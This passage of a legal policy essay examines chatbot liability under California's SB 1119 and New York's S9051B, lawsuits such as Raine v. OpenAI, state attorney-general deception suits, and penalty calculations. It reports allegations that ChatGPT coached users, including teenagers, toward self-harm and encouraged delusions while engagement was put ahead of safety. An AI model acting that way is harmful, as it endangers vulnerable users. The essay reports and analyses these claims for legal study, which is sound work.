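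That suit does not concern New York's chatbot law, which takes effect in January 2027. Most of SB 1119's duties begin six months later. Operators have reason to challenge both laws early, since NetChoice obtained its injunction against the design code before California could enforce it.

### Proving that a chatbot caused an injury

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, a few months after he died by suicide at the age of 16. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The family's case concerns the product's design as well as what it said. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. On their account, a design decision helped cause his death, and the jury can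 consider whether a safer design would have saved him.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, ChatGPT might have complied with a rule that required only referrals, even if the family is right about everything else ChatGPT wrote.

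Earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out OpenAI's liability, because a defendant can be liable for making an existing danger worse. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and it need not be the only cause. Another obstacle for the family is that US courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. There are exceptions, and lawyers will argue over whether they cover a chatbot that talked with someone for months.

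Statistics alone would rarely be enough to prove causation. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 distressed users would seriously injure themselves in a year anyway, and a badly designed chatbot raises the number to 30. The chatbot caused ten of the 30 injuries, so the chance that it caused any particular one is one in three. In a civil case, the family usually has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury. With no other evidence, all 30 families would lose, even though the chatbot caused ten of the injuries.

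Chat logs can provide that other evidence by showing what a person planned before a conversation and what changed during it. The details matter even when two deaths are part of the same event. In one case, a man killed his mother and then himself, and separate lawsuits blame ChatGPT for the two deaths. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined in April 2026 to pause the case before him, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that a chatbot's encouragement of delusions might have caused the killing but not the suicide, or the reverse, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He did not decide who was right.

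By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits from private plaintiffs. That month Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

A prosecutor enforcing a rule about outputs could avoid most of this. In Maya's case, the prosecutor would have to prove what the chatbot wrote, but not what Maya would have done without it.

### Suing over deception

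State attorneys general have found another way to avoid proving that a chatbot caused a particular injury. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which bar a company from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. They allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

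OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. It will probably also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

The states are following a method that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta has since agreed to settle other claims over children's safety for as much as $18 billion. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's case to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and to show legislators which chatbot behaviours they might prohibit.

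Deception law applies more to a company's statements about its chatbot than to the chatbot itself. An operator that promised nothing would be harder to sue under it, so the threat of such suits may lead companies to say less about safety. A duty to publish violation rates would prevent that. If an operator reported one violation in 10,000 conversations while its own records showed one in 1,000, a prosecutor could prove deception by comparing the two rates.

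### Penalties and the right to sue

California and New York differ in who can enforce their laws and how they count violations. New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

| | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm (or their parents) | The attorney general |
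| Largest penalty | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| Other remedies | Compensation, legal fees and court orders | Compensation, court orders, surrender of profits, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |

Neither law specifies how to count affected children or violations. Suppose 50,000 children use a chatbot whose operator negligently failed to take reasonable measures, and the chatbot encouraged 12 of them to self-harm. California's maximum penalty is $250 million if all 50,000 children count as "affected" and $60,000 if only the 12 do. New York's is $300,000 if the violations are 12 harmful conversations, but $1.25 billion if the operator commits a violation for each child offered an unsafe feature. A judge can choose a lower penalty, but neither side can predict the result. A legislature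 could fix this by tying the penalty to the number of violating conversations, estimated from a sample, so that an operator whose chatbot failed ten times as often would pay about ten times as much.

In California, Maya's parents could sue under SB 1119 for compensation. They would have to show that the violation caused her actual harm, and purely emotional harm would have to be serious. The June version of the bill also let families seek punitive damages, according to the Assembly committee, but the final text does not mention them. SB 243 is more generous to people with small losses, because anyone injured by a violation can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

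In New York, the family could complain to the attorney general or sue under ordinary injury law, but they could not sue under the new law. That protects operators from many weak lawsuits, but it makes enforcement depend on one office, which may have other priorities. California's combination of public and private enforcement seems better, because prosecutors can act before anyone proves an injury and a family can sue if prosecutors do nothing.

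### Is liability an outcome-based rule?

Liability resembles an outcome-based rule when a company must pay for the injuries it causes but can choose how to prevent them. Strict product liability comes closest, since a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. Negligence is partly about methods, because the court examines what precautions the company took.

Unlike a performance standard, liability applies only when someone can prove an injury. An operator may therefore pay nothing for thousands of replies that encouraged self-harm if no user was hurt, or if none could prove it. Liability also sets no acceptance limit, so the operator can keep its chatbot on the market as long as it can afford the damages, unless a court orders it to stop.

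Damages may be too low to change an operator's behaviour. Suppose a chatbot causes ten injuries a year, each worth $1 million in compensation, but only one of the ten victims sues and wins. The operator pays $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy a safeguard that costs $3 million a year, even if the safeguard would prevent all ten injuries and save society $10 million. Punitive damages could make up the difference, unless the operator went bankrupt before paying them.

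Liability is therefore too weak to be a government's only outcome-based rule for chatbots, but it can cover harms that legislators did not foresee, such as a new kind of manipulation that no test measures. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over records that they would not show a researcher. OpenAI has given the court the full transcripts of Adam Raine's conversations under seal, according to Particle.news. With the families' consent and a court's permission, a regulator could use records like these to write test cases based on real failures.
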